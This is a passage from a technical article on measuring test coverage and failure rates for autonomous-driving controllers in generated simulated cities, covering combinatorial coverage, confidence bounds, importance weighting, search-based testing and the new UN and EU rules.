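|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four kinds form six pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations (both present, only one or the other, neither), which makes 24. The four cities contain 19 of them, so total 2-way coverage is 79%. Kuhn and colleagues also use a stricter count, the share of pairs for which all four combinations occur. Only two of the six pairs, bus with pedestrian and cyclist with pedestrian, have all four, so this count gives 33%. In these cities, buses and cyclists always appear together or not at all, so a controller that had learned to stop for cyclists when the rule was to stop for buses could pass all four tests.

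Absence therefore has to count as a value too. With eight kinds there are 28 × 4 = 112 two-way combinations, and the city that contains every kind covers only 28 of them, because it never leaves anything out. Six cities are enough for all 112 if the tester chooses them well. One has all eight kinds, and the other five could have these:

- car, bus and truck;
- ambulance, police car and pedestrian;
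- car, ambulance and cyclist;
- bus, police car and scooter rider;
- truck, pedestrian, cyclist and scooter rider.

These six cities cover at most 336 of the 448 three-way combinations. A large test set built without such a plan can miss two-way combinations too. Kuhn and colleagues measured 7,489 tests that engineers had written for spacecraft software with 82 variables, and found that 18% of the pairs of variables lacked at least one combination of their values.

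The right value of t depends on how many factors must combine to cause a failure. According to *Autonomous Systems*, a page by the American standards institute NIST, nearly all failures involve at most six. It gives the example of a fatal crash that required four: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. The six-factor rule may be less reliable for learned controllers, since NIST also calls testing neural networks an unsolved problem. A network can respond slightly to every input at once, in which case no small group of factors explains the failure.

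The definition counts only valid combinations because some are impossible. *ComOpT* (2021), a testing tool, picks each new scenario to cover as many new combinations as it can while avoiding impossible ones, such as a left turn on a straight road.

Coverage of single variables is a much weaker measure. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the range of each variable into bins and reports 100% coverage after more than 1,000 scenarios. It uses 7 bins for the car's speed, 5 for the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed, 8 for the angle of approach and 9 for the starting distance. Nine scenarios could also reach 100%, because each scenario fills one bin of every variable. The four variables have 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 = 2,520 combinations, and 1,000 scenarios can cover at most 40% of them.

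### Scenario coverage in recorded traffic

Researchers who extract test scenarios from recordings ask whether the scenarios include everything in the system's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is supposed to drive) and whether they capture everything that happened in the recordings. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, propose one measure for the first question and three for the second. They reject counts of scenarios or kilometres as measures of coverage because neither has an upper limit, which leaves 100% coverage undefined.

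The tag-based measure sorts scenarios into categories, such as "cut-in", and attaches tags, such as "truck". N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is the number the tester wants for each combination of category and tag. The examples in the table are invented.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tag-based | Sum of min(n, N(L, C)) over all tags and categories, divided by n × tags × categories | Two tags, two categories, n = 10, counts of 40, 12, 3 and 0: (10 + 10 + 3 + 0)/40 = 0.575 |
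| Time-based (n = 1) | Moments that belong to at least one scenario / all moments | 45 of 60 seconds: 0.75 |
| Actor-based | Relevant road users that take part in a scenario / all relevant road users | 3 of 4 ambulances: 0.75 |
| Actor-over-time | Average, over relevant road users, of the share of their relevant time that they spend in a scenario | One ambulance for 4 of 10 seconds, another for all 10: 0.7 |

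The minimum in the tag-based formula prevents extra scenarios in one cell from hiding a gap in another. For example, forty scenarios with an ambulance do not make up for having none with a cyclist.

de Gelder and colleagues tried the measures on drone recordings of German motorways, from which they extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Tag-based coverage was 100% with n = 10 and fell for larger n. Time-based coverage was about 75%. In the remaining time, no other vehicle did anything on the list of categories, and adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would have raised the figure to 100% without any new driving. They warn that a category as vague as "driving on motorway" would do the same. Coverage can thus rise because the categories became coarser.

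For generated cities, the actor-over-time measure comes closest to measuring whether agents meet. A tester could define the relevant road users as all ambulances within 30 metres of the ego agent, and the scenarios as encounters in which one of the two has to give way. A low score would mean that the ambulances and the ego agent rarely had to give way to each other.

### What a pass rate estimates

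A generator gives every city x that it can produce a probability q(x). Let F(x) be 1 if the controller fails in that city and 0 if it passes. A random sample of cities then estimates

f_q = Σ q(x) · F(x)

which is the failure rate under the generator's own distribution. Suppose a controller fails in 10% of cities with an ambulance and 1% of those without. A recipe that puts ambulances in half its cities gives a failure rate of 5.5%, and one that puts them in 1% of cities gives about 1.1%, although the controller is the same. A pass rate published without its recipe is therefore hard to interpret.

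A perfect score still leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of passing n independent cities in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. So after 100 cities without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, and after 3,000 cities that it is below 0.1%. The bound requires independent cities that the developer has not already used to repair the controller.

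The same arithmetic applies to situations that a tester has yet to see. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes an approach that treats driving data as draws from an urn and computes how many draws it takes to see every category with a given certainty. A category that makes up one scenario in a thousand has a 95% chance of appearing within about 3,000 draws. The calculation covers only categories that can be drawn, and a generator can produce only those its author built into it.

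Testing for rare failures requires very large samples. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites a calculation that it would take over 11 billion miles of driving to demonstrate an autonomous vehicle's safety.

When a controller fails often, the uncertainty comes from the standard error. For the success rate of 0.29 that LogiCity's best learner achieved in hard mode over 100 episodes, it is

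√(0.29 × 0.71 / 100) ≈ 0.045

and the 95% range runs from about 0.20 to 0.38. The formula breaks down at the extremes, since 100 passes out of 100 would give a standard error of zero. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals, which avoid this problem. For 100 passes out of 100, the Wilson interval allows a failure rate of up to 3.7%. It is slightly wider than the 3/n rule because it is a two-sided interval.

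### Why 100 episodes from one mix are not 100 mixes

The 0.045 measures how much the result would vary if the tester drew another 100 episodes in the same way. If all the episodes share one agent mix, repeating them shows only how the controller performs in that mix.

Suppose the controller's success rate differs from mix to mix with a standard deviation of τ around an average of s. If a tester draws m mixes at random and runs k episodes in each, the variance of the measured success rate is

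τ²/m + (s(1 − s) − τ²)/(m·k)

More episodes shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. With s = 0.29 and an assumed τ of 0.10, three ways of spending 100 episodes give these standard errors:

| Mixes | Episodes per mix | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.045 |

With one mix, the true uncertainty is more than twice what the usual formula gives, and the tester cannot detect this because one mix provides no information about τ. LogiCity's picture task has this weakness because it uses a single test mix. Ten mixes are a large improvement. They also let the tester see whether failures are concentrated in one or two mixes, which a single episode in each of 100 mixes would hardly show.

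### From the generator's traffic to real traffic

Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic. The failure rate that matters on the road is then Σ p(x) · F(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

f_p = Σ p(x) · F(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the generator's own cities, with each failure weighted by w(x) = p(x)/q(x). A tester can therefore estimate the real rate from n generated cities as

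(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · F(xᵢ)

Importance weighting estimates the real failure rate by weighting each generated city by how common its type is in reality, divided by how common that type is among the generated cities. Suppose a controller fails in 10% of cities with an ambulance and 1% of the others, and ambulances occur in 1% of real situations but in half the generated cities. A city with an ambulance has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and any other city has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Among 1,000 generated cities, the tester would expect 50 failures with an ambulance and 5 without. The weighted estimate is (50 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98)/1,000 = 1.09%, which is the real failure rate.

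In this case the extra ambulances made the estimate worse. Most of the real failures happen without an ambulance, and the estimate depends on only five of those, each with a large weight. Its standard error is 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for 1,000 cities drawn directly from real traffic. If the controller failed only when an ambulance was present, the same sampling method would give a standard error about one-seventh that of direct sampling. Weighting helps when the generator oversamples the situations that cause most of the real failures, which the tester may not know in advance.

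Weighting cannot correct for situations the generator never produces. Where q(x) is zero, the situation contributes nothing to the estimate. LogiCity has no cyclists, for example. If cyclists were present in 2% of real situations, the true failure rate could be up to two percentage points above the estimate, however many cities the tester ran. The problem is milder when the generator does produce a situation, but very rarely. If something happens in 1% of real situations but in only one generated city in 10,000, its weight is 100. A tester who runs 1,000 cities will probably not see it, and if it does appear, a single failure would add ten percentage points to the estimate.

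The generator's probabilities are often easy to write down. The Scenic program that Fremont and colleagues used for their track tests drew the pedestrian's three values uniformly from ranges of 8 seconds, 3 metres and 2 seconds, so the density within those ranges is 1/(8 × 3 × 2) = 1/48. Calculating the real-world density would require knowing how often pedestrians stop partway across a road, how far they walk before stopping and how long they stop.

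Full cities need far more data than that. If 100,000 recorded moments with twelve road users were spread evenly over the 50,388 mixes, there would be about two per mix, even before considering positions or speeds. Estimating each variable separately and multiplying the results would need less data but would ignore how the variables depend on one another. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing research, said complex correlations like these were a difficulty.

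Recording more may not help either, because even unlimited data may leave gaps if the collection strategy is inadequate, according to the review *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). The nuPlan team, for example, left out night driving and heavy rain, so no amount of its data would show how common ambulances are in heavy rain. Recordings also show how people responded to a human driver. People will behave differently around a self-driving car that hesitates at junctions, so p depends on the controller under test.

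All of this assumes that a failure in simulation would be a failure on the road, which the track tests only partly supported.

### Random sampling and searching for failures

If one city in 10,000 makes a controller fail, random sampling needs 10,000 runs on average to find such a city. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, calls random and combinatorial sampling naive and contrasts them with guided searches such as VerifAI's bandit method.

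A random sample of cities can be used to estimate the failure rate under the recipe, with a margin of error, even if it finds no failures. A search can show that particular failures exist, and developers can replay and fix them, but its failure rate, like those in the LaneGCN tests, does not estimate the rate under the recipe. If a search finds no failures, the 3/n rule does not apply, because the cities were neither independent nor drawn from the recipe.

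*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu et al., 2026) compared ways of choosing 100 tests from a pool of 1,219 dangerous-looking events in a traffic simulator. Only 230 of the events were genuine failures of the driving system. Another 299 were dangerous situations without a failure, and 690 were artifacts caused by the simulation itself, such as an emergency stop where the map's roads did not connect. Counting the artifacts as failures would have quadrupled the failure count.

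| How the 100 tests were chosen | Genuine failures | Artifacts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15 | 55 | 0.24 |
| To maximise coverage | 17 | 58 | 0.24 |
| By highest risk score | 100 | 0 | 0.09 |
| By risk, coverage, realism and absence of artifacts | 99 | 0 | 0.23 |

Choosing events by risk found almost seven times as many failures as choosing at random, but the failures were much alike, and coverage fell by more than half. The combined method in the last row, which Cui and colleagues propose, kept nearly all the coverage. The comparison makes the methods that use risk scores look better than they would in a real search, because the simulator had already run every event in the pool. A real search has to guess which city will be dangerous before simulating it.

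The team built a second pool to resemble the output of a generative model. Choosing from it by risk alone let in 25 artifacts and found 61 genuine failures, fewer than the 71 found by choosing at random. A search for danger also picks up simulator faults that look dangerous.

Another comparison, by Klück and colleagues in 2023, included combinatorial testing. NIST quotes its finding that covering all three-way combinations revealed every fault type on the researchers' list, while search-based and random testing did not do so in every experiment.

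The number of different failures is a better summary of a search than the failure rate. In the ScenicRules tests, Chang and colleagues counted the distinct combinations of objectives that a controller violated. In the common scenarios with pedestrians, they found 291 for the rule-based controller and 350 for the learned one. Indaheng and colleagues found that the spread of sampled values over their allowed ranges varied little between programs, although the failure rates differed widely. But it is hard to decide which failures count as different. When Cui and colleagues had 141 of their own labels checked, the exact labels agreed in only 41% of cases, mostly because of disagreements over which failures were duplicates.

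### When testers can stop

Cui and colleagues separate three kinds of coverage: what the tester requested, what the simulator produced, and what remains after removing artifacts and duplicates. If a tester requests ten conditions, the simulator produces eight, and five remain after the removal, coverage is 0.8 before the removal and 0.5 after it. In their trial with DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images with a neural network, 304 of 360 requested drives ran to completion. For one controller on the longer drives, 58 of 90 ran to completion.

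One proposed rule is to stop testing when recent runs add little coverage and no new kinds of failure, the margin of error on the failure rate is small, artifacts are rare and no required condition is missing. In one trial, this rule ended testing after 66 runs. It can stop testing too early if the generator is narrow, because a recipe with few kinds of agent soon stops producing anything new. The only safeguard against this is the list of required conditions, which a person has to write.

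In interviews across several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), participants reported no established method for deciding when coverage or realism is sufficient. *From Research to Practice* included only one study on test completeness for end-to-end driving systems, where a single learned system does everything from sensing to steering. Practitioners considered that study highly relevant but still found it hard to set coverage targets and to tell how much coverage was achievable.

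### What regulators ask for

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that a system drives at least as well as a competent human, and any virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers must also document a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, according to *ADS* (2026), an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' online database of vehicle rules.

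In a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese representative who co-chaired the drafting group said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer that relies on generated cities will therefore have to defend its recipe and its coverage measure as well as report the pass rate. Draft guidance to the rules also discusses frameworks for judging whether a simulation is credible.

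The European Union is more specific in one narrow case, cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lists test scenarios one by one, including an object that testers place in up to eight positions, for example behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios within the system's operating conditions. It could use that power to request an agent mix that the manufacturer did not choose.
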